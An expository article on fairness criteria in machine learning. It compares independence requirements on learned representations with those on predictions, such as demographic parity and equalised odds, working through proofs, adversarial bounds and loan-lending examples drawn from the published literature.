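# Fair Representations and Fair Predictions: Two Levels at Which Independence from a Sensitive Attribute Can Be Required

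## Representations, predictions and fairness criteria

Research on fairness in machine learning studies how automated decisions about people differ between groups, such as men and women or Black and white loan applicants, and how to limit the differences that seem unjust. Many of the systems it studies work in two steps. An encoder turns the raw data about a person into an internal code, called the representation, and a predictor computes a score or a decision from it. A fairness criterion can require that the representation carry no information about a person's group, or only that the predictions be even across groups.

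An auditor has to measure different things to check the two requirements, and different parties are in a position to impose them. The requirements are easy to confuse, partly because the people who first proposed removing information about the sensitive attribute from the representation did so to make decisions fair.

### From an application to a decision

Take a bank that decides on loan applications. For each applicant it holds a set of features X: income, existing debts, payment history, postcode. An encoder maps X to a representation Z, which might be a list of 32 numbers or just a label for one of a few typical customers. A downstream predictor takes Z, and nothing else, and outputs a score R between 0 and 1, its estimate of the chance that the applicant will repay. The bank then picks a threshold t and approves everyone whose score exceeds it. Approval is Ŷ = 1, refusal is Ŷ = 0, and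 the whole chain is

X → Z → R → Ŷ

Two more quantities are not part of the chain. The sensitive attribute A is the group membership that the fairness question is about; with two groups, it takes the values 0 and 1. The true outcome Y is the outcome being predicted, here 1 for an applicant who repays and 0 for one who defaults. A group's base rate, π, is the share of its members whose true outcome is positive. If 80% of group 0 and 60% of group 1 repay, then π₀ = 0.8 and π₁ = 0.6. Much of what follows depends on whether the two base rates are equal.

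Y is the recorded outcome, which may differ from the true one. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (Chouldechova and Roth, 2018) gives the example of models that predict whether a released prisoner will commit another crime. The training data show who was arrested rather than who reoffended, and there is reason to believe that arrests, especially for drug crimes, fall more heavily on minority populations that the police watch more closely. In lending, some outcomes are missing altogether, because banks never find out whether the people they turned down would have repaid.

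### Why deleting the attribute is not enough

Deleting A from the data before training is an ineffective precaution, according to *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), because other features usually reveal the attribute. The paper calls this approach "fairness through unawareness", and the revealing features are known as redundant encodings. Postcode is the standard example. Where neighbourhoods are segregated, a lender that refuses applicants from certain postcodes in effect refuses applicants of certain races, a practice long known in American banking as redlining. The effect can occur without intent. When Amazon introduced free same-day delivery, its service area excluded predominantly Black ZIP codes in some cities. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (Kilbertus, 2021) lists this example among the harms that machine learning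 could plausibly produce.

Data can reveal a person's group even when no single column does. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) point out in *Fairness Through Awareness* that months of online activity can hold a person's group "embedded holographically in the history", spread over many weak clues. They argue that deleting the fields for sex and sexual interest from a Facebook profile almost surely does not hide that a man is gay, because an informal study had found a way to predict this from the preferences of his male friends.

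Ignoring the attribute can also cause harm. Dwork and colleagues imagine a minority whose most talented students go into engineering, while the majority's most talented go into finance. An employer that doesn't know this and recruits from economics courses will pick the wrong members of the minority because it ignores group membership.

So a useful requirement has to concern what the data reveal, whichever columns they happen to contain. Statistical independence is the tool for that.

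### Independence, overall and given the outcome

Two quantities are independent if learning one of them tells you nothing about the other. For a representation and a sensitive attribute the notation is Z ⟂ A, and it means that every set S of possible codes is equally likely in both groups:

P(Z ∈ S | A = 0) = P(Z ∈ S | A = 1)

Conditional independence, Z ⟂ A | Y, requires the two groups to have the same distribution of codes among people with the same true outcome. Repayers in one group are compared with repayers in the other, and defaulters with defaulters.

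A representation can satisfy Z ⟂ A | Y and still carry information about A. Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants, with the base rates above, so that 800 repay in group 0 and 600 in group 1. An encoder with only two codes, "high" and "low", assigns "high" to 90% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in both groups. Then Z ⟂ A | Y holds exactly, but 760 people in group 0 get the code "high" (720 repayers and 40 defaulters), against 620 in group 1 (540 and 80). Someone who sees only the code "high" can infer a 55% probability that the applicant is from group 0, up from 50%. This small leak comes entirely from the difference in base rates.

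Independence is rarely exact in practice, so researchers measure how far a representation departs from it. One measure is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. In the example, the distance between the two groups' codes is 0.76 − 0.62 = 0.14. Researchers cannot compute this distance directly for a code of several hundred numbers, so they usually substitute a probe, a classifier trained afterwards to recover A from Z. If the probe succeeds, Z contains information about A. Failure is weaker evidence that the information is absent, because a better classifier might have succeeded.

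### The four criteria

Crossing the two places to impose independence with the two ways of stating it gives four criteria.

| | Overall | Among people with the same true outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Representation** | Representation independence: Z ⟂ A | Outcome-conditional representation independence: Z ⟂ A ∣ Y |
| **Prediction** | Demographic parity: Ŷ ⟂ A | Equalised odds: Ŷ ⟂ A ∣ Y |

For a yes-or-no decision, the criteria in the bottom row reduce to a few rates. Demographic parity means both groups receive the positive decision equally often, P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1), and the parity gap is the difference between the two sides. Equalised odds means the groups have equal true positive rates (the share of repayers who get a loan) and equal false positive rates (the share of defaulters who get one). The odds gap is commonly defined as the sum of the absolute differences in these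 two rates. If the bank in the example approves everyone with the code "high", its odds gap is zero and its parity gap is 14 percentage points.

Equal opportunity weakens equalised odds by requiring equal rates for only one outcome. Hardt and colleagues apply it to the outcome they regard as advantaged, Y = 1. In lending, people who would repay must have the same chance of a loan in every group, but the criterion places no condition on people who would default.

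Both prediction criteria can also apply to the score R. If R ⟂ A | Y, then any threshold on R gives decisions that satisfy equalised odds, as Hardt and colleagues note. So does any other rule that uses only R.

Calibration within groups has no cell in the table because it runs in the other direction. It fixes the score and looks at the outcome:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r, for every score r and every group a

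Of the applicants with a score of 0.9, nine in ten should repay, in each group. The bank in the example cannot manage this with its two codes. Among people coded "high", 95% repay in group 0 and 87% in group 1, so whatever single score the predictor attaches to "high" will be wrong for at least one group, even though equalised odds holds. (Hardt and colleagues also define a weaker property, "matching frequencies", which requires the repayment rate at each score to be equal across groups without requiring it to match the score.)

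Hardt and colleagues calculated how much the choice of rule affects a lender's profit, using a sample of 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 and taking race, divided into four groups, as the sensitive attribute. They assumed the lender would profit from anyone whose risk of default is below 18%, and compared its profit under several rules with the most it could earn by setting a separate threshold for each group.

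| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Same threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

With a single threshold, Black applicants who would not have defaulted found it significantly harder to get a loan than non-defaulters from other groups. Demographic parity reversed this. The percentages depend on a simplified model of a lender and on counting default on any account as the outcome, so they are better read as a ranking of the criteria for this dataset than as a general estimate of what fairness costs a lender.

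Chouldechova and Roth stress that these statistical criteria all protect the average member of a group but guarantee little to any particular person or to smaller groups within it.

Terms and notation vary across the literature. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, complain of "wildly inconsistent terminology and notation". Demographic parity is often called "statistical parity" or "group fairness". Several papers write S for the sensitive attribute, and *Fairness Through Awareness* uses A for the set of possible decisions.

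### Where the criteria came from

Arguments over how to define fairness quantitatively are older than machine learning. In the 1960s and 1970s, after the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, psychologists often argued over how to define it for tests used in hiring and college admissions. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2018) cites studies of whether the Scholastic Aptitude Test was biased between Black and white students in integrated colleges.

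The modern line of work on representations starts with Dwork and colleagues. They proposed individual fairness, the principle that people who are similar with respect to the task should be treated similarly. Applying it requires an agreed measure of how similar people are. They thought statistical parity was useful because it neutralises redundant encodings, but inadequate as a definition of fairness. An employer could satisfy it at the interview stage by inviting unqualified members of a minority, then cite their failures to justify discrimination later.

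Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, dropped the assumption that someone would supply the similarity measure, and had an algorithm learn the representation from data. Their Z assigns each person, with some randomness, to one of a fixed number of prototypes. Their central condition is representation independence, which requires that, for each prototype, a random member of one group is as likely to be assigned to it as a random member of the other. They acknowledge that this does not directly encode the aim that decisions be fair. They chose the indirect approach because they envisaged an impartial party building the representation and a vendor using it to classify people, and because the same representation could be reused for other decisions.

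In 2016, Hardt and colleagues returned to fairness criteria for predictions. They objected that demographic parity allows a lender to choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, so long as the approval rates match. They also objected that when base rates differ, it forbids even a perfect predictor (Ŷ = Y), which would approve 80% of one group and 60% of the other in the example above. Equalised odds always permits the perfect predictor. It is also easy to check, because an auditor needs only Ŷ, A and Y for each person, not the features or the inside of the model.

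In *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018) applied the conditioning on the outcome Y to the representation Z. They compared the distributions of Z between groups, both overall and among people with the same outcome, and used each comparison to target a different fairness criterion for predictions.

### Data producers and data users

Fairness requirements can apply to a representation as well as to the decisions that affect people's lives. The case for applying them to the representation, which applicants never see, is that the party holding the data is often not the party making the decisions.

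Dwork and colleagues took their example from a report in The Wall Street Journal. An advertising network tracked visitors to websites and sorted them into 66 categories. One category, "White Picket Fences", covered people aged 25 to 44 with children, some college education and a household income just over $50,000. Capital One used a visitor's category to decide which credit card to show them. The worry was steering, the illegal practice of guiding minorities towards worse credit offers. Dwork and colleagues wanted a guarantee that did not depend on knowing or trusting the card company.

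In *Provably Fair Representations*, McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2017) turned this into an arrangement with three roles. A data producer, such as a credit bureau, learns an encoder and releases only Z. A data user, such as a bank, trains its own predictor on Z and its own records of who repaid. The producer gives a regulator a guarantee about how unfair any decision based on Z could be. The producer needs X and A but not Y, which suits a market where the bank owns the repayment records. The producer can do without Y only for the criteria in the left-hand column of the table. To make Z independent of A given Y, it must have Y, and so must know at least one task that the data will serve.

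The producer cannot know who will use the data or why. Madras and colleagues distinguish an indifferent vendor, who wants accurate predictions and does not care whether they are fair, from an adversarial vendor, who tries to discriminate. To protect against both, the producer has to plan for the adversarial vendor.

The same arrangement can exist inside a single firm. *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) describes a company whose leadership sets the fairness criterion and whose data team prepares the representation. The engineering, sales and marketing teams then train whatever models they like on it. The alternative, auditing every team's model, can become prohibitively expensive.

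A bank has much less reason to remove sensitive information from the code Z if it trains one model for its own use and its regulator can inspect the decisions. It can compute its parity gap or odds gap directly and adjust its thresholds if it dislikes the result. Whether the bank would gain or lose by also imposing a criterion on Z depends on how the two rows of the table are related. A predictor that takes only Z cannot use information that Z lacks, so removing information from Z must give the predictions some protection. But Z can contain a lot of information about sex or race that a particular predictor ignores. We therefore need to know when a requirement at one level guarantees the requirement at the other, when it demands more than the other needs, and when the two cannot both be met.

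## What an independent representation guarantees

A predictor that takes only Z can treat two people differently only by chance or because their codes differ. So if the codes have the same distribution in every group, no rule that uses only the codes can produce different approval rates across groups. This guarantee is the main reason to impose a criterion on the representation.

### The proof and its condition

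Suppose a predictor approves everyone whose code lies in some set S. Its approval rate in group a is the share of the group with a code in S:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Z ∈ S | A = a)

Representation independence makes the right-hand side equal in the two groups, whatever S is. The left-hand side is therefore equal too, which is demographic parity. The same holds if the predictor uses chance, approving a person with code z with probability g(z). Its approval rate in a group is the average of g(z) over the group's codes, so two groups with the same distribution of codes have the same approval rate.

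Kairouz, Liao and colleagues (2019) prove the same result in *Generating Fair Universal Representations using Adversarial Models*. They use the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which states that processing Z cannot add to the information it carries about A. Their version allows several sensitive attributes at once. If Z is independent of sex and race together, it is independent of each separately.

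A representation can be independent of sex and of race separately but still depend on the two in combination. In four groups of equal size, for example, 60% of Black women and white men might get the code "high", compared with 40% of white women and Black men. Half of each sex and half of each race would then get "high", so a producer who checks sex and race one at a time would find no dependence, even though Black women get the code 1.5 times as often as white women.

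The proof assumes that the predictor's only information about a person is Z. The theorem does not cover a bank that combines Z with its own file of names and postcodes, because the bank's decisions then also depend on data that the producer did not process. Checking that the extra data is independent of A is not enough, because two sources that each reveal nothing about the group can reveal it when combined.

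The theorem also limits only what the user of Z can do, not what the encoder can do. Hardt and colleagues objected that demographic parity lets a lender choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021), in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, answer that limiting the information Z carries about A rules this out, since nobody working from Z can tell the groups apart well enough to apply different standards to them. This is true of the lender, but an encoder with access to A could give the code "high" to the 60% of group 0 with the best prospects and to a random 60% of group 1. Z would be exactly independent of A, and a lender who approved everyone coded "high" would unknowingly be choosing carelessly in group 1.

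### All predictors or one predictor

Parity for every predictor also implies representation independence. Suppose that every yes-or-no function of Z satisfies parity, and take any set S of codes. The function that answers "yes" inside S and "no" outside it is one of these functions, so P(Z ∈ S | A = 0) = P(Z ∈ S | A = 1). Since S could be any set, this is the definition of Z ⟂ A. Together with the first proof, it gives an exact equivalence:

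Z ⟂ A holds if and only if every yes-or-no function of Z satisfies demographic parity.

Formally, the two levels therefore differ in whether independence is required for all predictors computed from Z or only for one. A bank that satisfies demographic parity has shown that one function of Z gives equal approval rates, but other functions of Z may still give unequal rates.

A small example shows how little. Let Z take three values, with these shares in each group:

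| Code | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| low | 50% | 10% |
| mid | 10% | 50% |
| high | 40% | 40% |

With three codes there are eight possible yes-or-no rules, and it is easy to go through them all.

| Codes approved | Approved in group 0 | Approved in group 1 | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| all | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| high | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| low or mid | 60% | 60% | 0 |
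| mid or high | 50% | 90% | 40 |
| low | 50% | 10% | 40 |
| mid | 10% | 50% | 40 |
| low or high | 90% | 50% | 40 |

A bank that approves only applicants encoded as "high" satisfies parity exactly. If it later approves "mid" as well, it will approve 50% of one group and 90% of the other, even with the same encoder and the same applicants.

The bank in this example probably works with a score and a threshold, and for scores there is a criterion of intermediate strength. Score independence, R ⟂ A, means that the score has the same distribution in both groups. It is equivalent to parity at every threshold, because the shares of a group that score above each possible threshold determine the whole distribution. It even covers rules that are not thresholds, such as approving only a middle band of scores. The three criteria form a chain:

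Z ⟂ A ⟹ R ⟂ A ⟹ Ŷ ⟂ A

Neither implication holds in reverse. Suppose the bank's scores are 0.3 for "low", 0.6 for "mid" and 0.9 for "high". A threshold of 0.8 satisfies parity, but a threshold of 0.5 gives the 40-point gap, so parity of the decision does not imply independence of the score. Now suppose another bank finds "low" and "mid" equally risky and gives both a score of 0.45. In each group, 60% of people score 0.45 and 40% score 0.9, so the score is independent of A and any threshold this bank chooses satisfies parity. Z still depends on A, however, so an insurer that buys the same codes and has a reason to separate "low" from "mid" will still produce the gap.

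One can also read score independence as representation independence for a representation that consists of a single number. This matters when one firm uses another firm's score R as an input, because if R ⟂ A, any later prediction made from R alone is also independent of A.

### The largest gap that a user can produce

Real representations are never exactly independent of A, so the useful question is how large a parity gap a given amount of dependence allows. Write p₀(z) and p₁(z) for the shares of the two groups that have code z. A predictor that approves code z with probability g(z) has the gap

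|Σ g(z) × (p₀(z) − p₁(z))|

An unrestricted user who wants to discriminate can make the gap as large as possible by approving every code that is more common in group 0 and refusing every other code. Doing the opposite gives the same gap in favour of group 1. This maximum gap is the total variation distance between the groups' codes, which equals half the sum of |p₀(z) − p₁(z)| over all codes. In the example it is ½ × (0.40 + 0.40 + 0) = 0.40, and a user can reach it by approving only "low".

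The total variation distance also determines the highest balanced accuracy a probe can reach. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of group 0 and group 1 that the probe identifies correctly. Random guessing gives 0.50. The best possible probe reaches (1 + total variation distance) / 2, which is 0.70 here. It guesses group 0 for "low" and group 1 for "mid", and its guess for "high" doesn't affect its balanced accuracy.

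Madras and colleagues turn this connection into a bound that a producer can use while training an encoder. They call the probe an adversary. It receives Z, outputs a guess h of the person's group, and tries to maximise

L(h) = P(h = 0 | A = 0) + P(h = 1 | A = 1) − 1

which is twice the balanced accuracy, minus one. Take any predictor that approves group 0 more often than group 1. An adversary can copy it, guessing group 0 whenever the predictor approves and group 1 whenever it refuses. The first term of L is then the approval rate in group 0, and the second is one minus the approval rate in group 1. Their sum minus one is the difference between the approval rates, so the copying adversary scores exactly the predictor's parity gap. (If the predictor favours group 1, the adversary reverses its guesses.) The optimal adversary does at least as well as any copy, so its score is at least the parity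 gap of every predictor that uses Z.

The copying adversary receives only Ŷ. Madras and colleagues note that if the producer trains against an adversary that receives decisions rather than codes, the penalty amounts to adding that one predictor's parity gap to the training objective. Such an adversary would score zero against the bank that approves only "high", while one that receives Z would score 0.40. The adversary's input therefore determines whether the criterion applies to one predictor or to all of them.

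Using balanced accuracy is important here. Suppose that group 0 makes up 90% of applicants. Among people coded "mid", 9 in 14 now come from group 0, even though the code is five times as common in group 1. The probe with the highest ordinary accuracy therefore guesses group 0 for every code. It is right 90% of the time, which is no better than guessing group 0 without seeing Z. An auditor might conclude that Z contains no information about the group, even though the worst gap is still 40 points. Madras and colleagues give both groups equal weight in L, and warn that cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, can be a misleading objective for an adversary when the groups differ in size.

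Later work treats the optimal adversary's score as a certificate. *FARE* (2022) defines a fairness certificate as an upper bound on the parity gap of any classifier that any data user trains on the representation. *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations* (2020) uses the same definition and examines when a producer can trust a certificate computed from a sample. This is difficult if the code is a list of continuous numbers, because no two people in the sample will share a code. Some function of Z then separates the sampled groups perfectly, so the distance computed over all functions is 1 even if the true distance is 0. With only three codes, the producer can estimate the distance by counting how many people in each group receive each code.

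### Mutual information

Many methods limit a different quantity, the mutual information I(Z; A), which measures how much knowing Z reduces uncertainty about A. It is zero exactly when Z and A are independent. The data-processing inequality gives I(Ŷ; A) ≤ I(Z; A), so if I(Z; A) is zero, Ŷ is also independent of A. Gupta and colleagues point out that if I(Z; A) is small but not zero, the inequality "alone implies nothing about statistical parity", because it compares amounts of information, while a parity gap is a difference between rates.

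They supply the missing step. Let w be the share of people in group 1, and Δ the parity gap of any predictor that uses only Z. Their theorem, for two groups, is

I(Z; A) ≥ (1 − w) × f(w × Δ) + w × f((1 − w) × Δ)

where f(v) is the larger of ln((2 + v)/(2 − v)) − 2v/(2 + v) and v²/2 + v⁴/36 + v⁶/288.

The proof by Gupta and colleagues has three steps. They first show that the parity gap cannot exceed V, the sum of |p₀(z) − p₁(z)| over all codes. They then write the mutual information as a weighted average of two divergences, each between one group's distribution of codes and the whole population's. Finally, they apply a 1975 inequality, by which a divergence between two distributions is at least f of the summed difference between them. Since f is increasing, a producer who lowers I(Z; A) lowers the upper bound on the parity gap of every predictor.

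*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) notes, when it restates the theorem, that the result limits an increasing function of the gap. A producer therefore has to invert the function to get a limit on the gap itself, and that limit can be loose. In the three-code example with equal groups, I(Z; A) is 0.146 nats (0.21 bits), which gives a limit of 1.07, and this rules nothing out because the gap cannot exceed 1. The limit can easily be tightened. V is twice the total variation distance, so the gap cannot exceed V/2, and replacing Δ by 2Δ in the formula lowers the limit to 0.54, compared with a true maximum of 0.40.

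Small amounts of information can still permit sizeable gaps between groups, because for small gaps the required information grows with the square of the gap. Suppose a two-valued code marks 57% of one group and 43% of another of equal size. The mutual information between the code and group membership is just under 0.01 nats, yet a user who approves the marked people produces a 14-point gap in approval rates.

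The mutual information also depends on the sizes of the groups. If group 1 in the three-code example shrinks from half of the population to a tenth, the mutual information falls from 0.146 to 0.056 nats, while the worst gap stays at 40 points. For more than two groups, Gupta and colleagues' bound weakens as the smallest group's share of the population shrinks. A producer who reports only the mutual information may therefore give the least protection to small minorities, the people the guarantee is often intended for.

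### Why a weak adversary gives no bound

The bound of Madras and colleagues holds for the optimal adversary. Any actual probe can score no higher than the optimal one, so its score is only a lower limit on the worst gap. A producer who wants to promise that no user can exceed some gap needs an upper limit.

A probe can completely miss even the largest possible gap between the groups. Suppose Z consists of two coin flips that always agree for members of group 0 and always differ for members of group 1. Each flip taken separately is independent of the group, so a logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum of the flips, will predict a probability of one half for everybody. But a user who approves people whose flips agree will approve all of group 0 and nobody in group 1.

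Gupta and colleagues make the same point in terms of information. A classifier's success at predicting A from Z gives a lower bound on I(Z; A). Adversarial training pushes this bound down, but the producer needs an upper bound. In practice the set of classifiers must be restricted, so the lower bound can be arbitrarily far below the true information. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) likewise concludes that training against an adversary of limited capacity can reach only approximate parity.

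Gupta and colleagues also found this problem in practice when they tested published methods on Adult, a dataset from the 1994 American census. The task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, and the sensitive attribute is sex. For some adversarial methods, a classifier trained directly on Z could not recover sex. The researchers then applied standard scaling, a routine step that shifts and rescales each number in the code to have mean 0 and variance 1. After scaling, a model no more complex than the original adversary recovered sex easily. Some of these representations also led to larger parity gaps than an ordinary model trained on the raw data without regard to fairness. Rescaling cannot add information about sex, so the code must have contained it from the start, in a form the adversary had failed to learn.

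One response is to promise less. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Fair Learning*, prove a guarantee for a restricted class of predictors. They measure dependence by distance covariance, which compares the distances between people's codes with the distances between their sensitive attributes and is zero only under independence. For two groups with population shares p and q, the gap in average score is at most

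M / (2pq) × distance covariance

where M limits how sharply the predictor may react to small differences between codes. The factor in front is 2M for groups of equal size and about 5.6M if one group has a tenth of the population.

The restriction is necessary. Suppose everyone in group 0 has the code 0.500 and everyone in group 1 has 0.501. The distance covariance is tiny, and a predictor that changes smoothly with the code will give both groups nearly the same score. But a rule that approves everyone below 0.5005 will approve all of group 0 and none of group 1. Shi and colleagues therefore add an error term when they extend the within-outcome version of their bound from smooth scores to yes-or-no decisions. Their guarantee suits a producer who knows roughly what kind of model the users will train. If a user might try to discriminate, the relevant quantity is the total variation distance,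 which is 1 in this example.

### With one known task, the two levels coincide

For a fixed representation Z, requiring independence of Z is stricter than requiring independence of the predictions. Pouget and colleagues show that this difference disappears if the producer may choose the representation and there is only one task. Suppose the producer evaluates Z by training a classifier g to predict one known outcome from it, and reports the accuracy and parity gap of g. The producer could replace Z with g(Z), which has only two values, and report the same numbers.

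The replacement is also easier to certify, because a two-valued code allows only four classifiers: approve everyone, approve nobody, follow the code, or reverse it. The first two have no parity gap, and the other two have the same gap as g. If the original predictions satisfied parity, the new representation is exactly independent of A.

In the three-code example, the producer would release "high" or "not high". The shares are 40% and 60% in both groups, so the total variation distance falls from 0.40 to 0 and the best probe's accuracy falls from 0.70 to 0.50. The bank that approves only "high" can still make the same decisions.

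When there is a single known task and the encoder is unrestricted, requiring an independent representation reduces accuracy no more than requiring demographic parity of the predictions. Every predictor built on an independent representation satisfies demographic parity, and any predictor that satisfies demographic parity can serve as its own independent representation. The two requirements therefore allow the same predictors, so the most accurate one is the same under both.

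The stricter criterion therefore adds something only when the representation will be used for other tasks or by other users. A two-valued code about loan repayment is nearly useless to a hospital or an insurer. Pouget and colleagues argue that judging a method on a single task rewards it for discarding whatever that task doesn't need. They built TransFair, a benchmark that tests representations on tasks the encoder was not trained for.

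The producer also cannot handle two tasks by releasing two predictions that each satisfy parity. Suppose the first of the two coin flips decides a loan and the second an insurance policy. Each decision has equal approval rates in both groups, but together they reveal everyone's group. To protect users who see both, the producer has to make the pair independent of A.

Independence alone does not ensure that Z is useful, since random noise is also independent of A. A producer who doesn't know the tasks therefore needs some other way to keep Z useful. Kairouz and colleagues limit how far the representation may depart from the original data on average, and look for the one that reveals least about A within that limit.

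### When the outcome itself is independent of the group

All this matters even if base rates are equal across groups. A predictor that got every case right would then satisfy parity, but *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Abbati and colleagues, 2019) shows that the best available predictor may still violate it.

Their counterexample has one binary feature, X = min(Y, A), which is 1 only if both Y and A are 1. In lending, this could be a credit file that shows a "good record" only for people who will repay and who belong to group 1, perhaps because the file covers only the banks that group 1 uses. The groups are equally large and half of each group repays, so Y is independent of A. Everyone with a good record will repay. A third of the people without one will repay, because they consist of all of group 0 and the defaulters in group 1.

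Locatello and colleagues consider a predictor that approves people with these probabilities. It approves one third of group 0 and two thirds of group 1, a 33-point gap, even though the groups repay equally often. A bank that instead approves everyone more likely than not to repay makes as few errors as possible using the file. It approves nobody in group 0 and half of group 1. This 50-point gap equals the total variation distance between the groups' files, so in this example a bank that cares only about accuracy produces as large a gap as one that sets out to discriminate.

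The cause is that X mixes, or "entangles" in the paper's term, information about Y with information about A. Y and A are independent in the population but dependent among people with the same X. Locatello and colleagues caution that there may then be no representation that allows both good and fair predictions, because the two kinds of information cannot be separated within a single bit. They add that this may be less of a problem with real data.

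They also measured how often the problem arises with learned representations. They used 12,600 models that several of them had trained without labels for an earlier study, on seven image datasets whose underlying factors are known and independent of each other. They treated each factor in turn as the outcome and another as the sensitive attribute, and trained more than 90,000 predictors. Their unfairness score was the total variation distance between the overall predictions and the predictions for each value of the sensitive factor, averaged over those values. It reached 15% to 25% on five of the seven datasets. These figures show that ordinary training can produce the effect, but they don't indicate its size for people, because the pictures were of objects.

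Disentangled representations, which keep the factors in separate components, tended to produce smaller gaps. Five of six measures of disentanglement correlated with lower unfairness on every dataset. The correlation weakened after the researchers adjusted for accuracy, and on one dataset it disappeared for several measures. They warn that a different collection of models might give a different result.

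A disentangled representation is almost the opposite of an independent one. Suppose one component of Z contains Y, another contains A, and the two components are independent of each other. The best predictor of Y then does not use the second component, and it satisfies parity without any constraint. But the total variation distance between the groups' distributions of Z is 1, and a user can read someone's group directly from Z.

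## Criteria that take the true outcome into account

A perfect predictor violates parity when base rates differ, so representation independence rules it out too. Outcome-conditional representation independence, Z ⟂ A | Y, allows a perfect predictor because it doesn't depend on what share of each group repays. But this criterion uses the recorded outcome as the true one, even where the records are biased.

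In *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have mostly enforced the unconditional criterion and that the conditional one is preferable when base rates differ. They support much of this argument with a few short proofs.

### The guarantee within each outcome

Take a predictor that approves everyone whose code lies in some set S. Its true positive rate in group a is the share of that group's repayers with a code in S:

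P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Z ∈ S | Y = 1, A = a)

If Z ⟂ A | Y, the right-hand side is equal in the two groups, so the true positive rates are equal. Replacing Y = 1 with Y = 0 gives equal false positive rates. Together, these two equalities are equalised odds. The proof is the same as the earlier one for parity, applied once to repayers and once to defaulters. It also holds for randomised predictors and for scores cut at any threshold.

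Conversely, if every yes-or-no function of Z satisfies equalised odds, then Z ⟂ A | Y, by the same reasoning as for parity. A producer who cares only about equal opportunity need only match the groups' distributions of codes among repayers.

As before, the predictor must use no information about a person except Z. The guarantee also applies only to the outcome Y that the producer conditioned on. If an insurer uses the bank's codes to predict claims, the distribution of codes may differ between the two groups among claimants, even if it is the same among repayers.

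The conditional criterion can be written as I(Z; A | Y) = 0, where I is mutual information. A representation can meet this criterion and still be correlated with the attribute, so *An Information Geometric Approach to Fairness with Equalized Odds Constraint* (Zamani, Özgür and Skoglund, 2025) adds a second constraint. It limits how much the mix of groups among people with any given code can differ from the mix in the whole population.

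### An adversary that also sees the outcome

Madras and colleagues prove a bound on the odds gap to match their bound on the parity gap. The adversary now receives both Z and Y, guesses the person's group, and tries to maximise

L(h) = P(h = 0 | A = 0, Y = 0) + P(h = 1 | A = 1, Y = 0) + P(h = 0 | A = 0, Y = 1) + P(h = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1) − 2

All four combinations of group and outcome have equal weight, however few people each contains. An adversary that always guesses the same group scores 0, and one that is always right scores 2.

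The proof again uses an adversary that copies the predictor, now separately for each outcome. Among repayers, the adversary guesses the favoured group for everyone the predictor approves and the other group for everyone the predictor refuses. Its score is the difference in true positive rates. It does the same among defaulters, where the predictor may favour the other group, and scores the difference in false positive rates. These two differences add up to the predictor's odds gap. The optimal adversary scores at least as well as this copy, so the optimal adversary's score is an upper bound on the odds gap of every predictor that uses Z.

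The adversary needs Y because it may have to reverse its guesses for one outcome but not the other. Suppose half of each group repays. A lender approves 90% of repayers and 10% of defaulters in group 0, but 60% of repayers and 40% of defaulters in group 1. The lender therefore approves half of each group, so an adversary given only the decision scores zero. An adversary also given Y scores 0.30 among repayers and 0.30 among defaulters, for a total of 0.60. If we treat the lender's decision as the representation Z, then Z ⟂ A holds exactly, but the odds gap is 60 points even though the base rates are equal.

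The optimal adversary's score is the total variation distance between the groups' codes among repayers, plus the same distance among defaulters. For parity, the corresponding bound was exact, because the optimal adversary and the most discriminatory predictor could use the same rule. The bound for equalised odds can be too pessimistic, because the adversary sees Y and the predictor does not. Consider these shares:

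| Code | Repayers, group 0 | Repayers, group 1 | Defaulters, group 0 | Defaulters, group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | 50% | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| mid | 10% | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| high | 40% | 40% | 20% | 60% |

Both distances are 0.40, so the optimal adversary scores 0.80. To reach that score, it must separate "low" from "mid" among repayers but treat them alike among defaulters. A predictor must use one rule for everybody, so its odds gap can be at most 0.60, for example when it approves only "low". A producer who reports 0.80 therefore gives a valid guarantee, but a looser one than necessary.

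### Parity and equalised odds in one example

The table compares three ways of approving loans for two groups of 100 applicants each, with base rates of 60% and 40%. In the first, the bank ranks applicants perfectly and approves the best 50 in each group. In the second, it approves exactly those who will repay. In the third, it predicts imperfectly but equally well in both groups, approving 90% of repayers and 10% of defaulters. Each cell gives the figure for group 0 and then for group 1.

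| Rule | Approved | True positive rate | False positive rate | Error rate | Parity gap (points) | Odds gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best 50% of each group | 50%, 50% | 83%, 100% | 0%, 17% | 10%, 10% | 0 | 33 |
| Perfect prediction | 60%, 40% | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 20 | 0 |
| Equal error rates | 58%, 42% | 90%, 90% | 10%, 10% | 10%, 10% | 16 | 0 |

The first rule could come from an encoder that labels people as being in the top or bottom half of their own group. That label is independent of A, yet the bank refuses 10 of the 60 repayers in group 0 and none of the 40 in group 1. It also lends to 10 of the 60 defaulters in group 1 and to none in group 0. So representation independence does not imply equalised odds. The other two rules satisfy equalised odds but violate parity, so equalised odds does not imply representation independence either.

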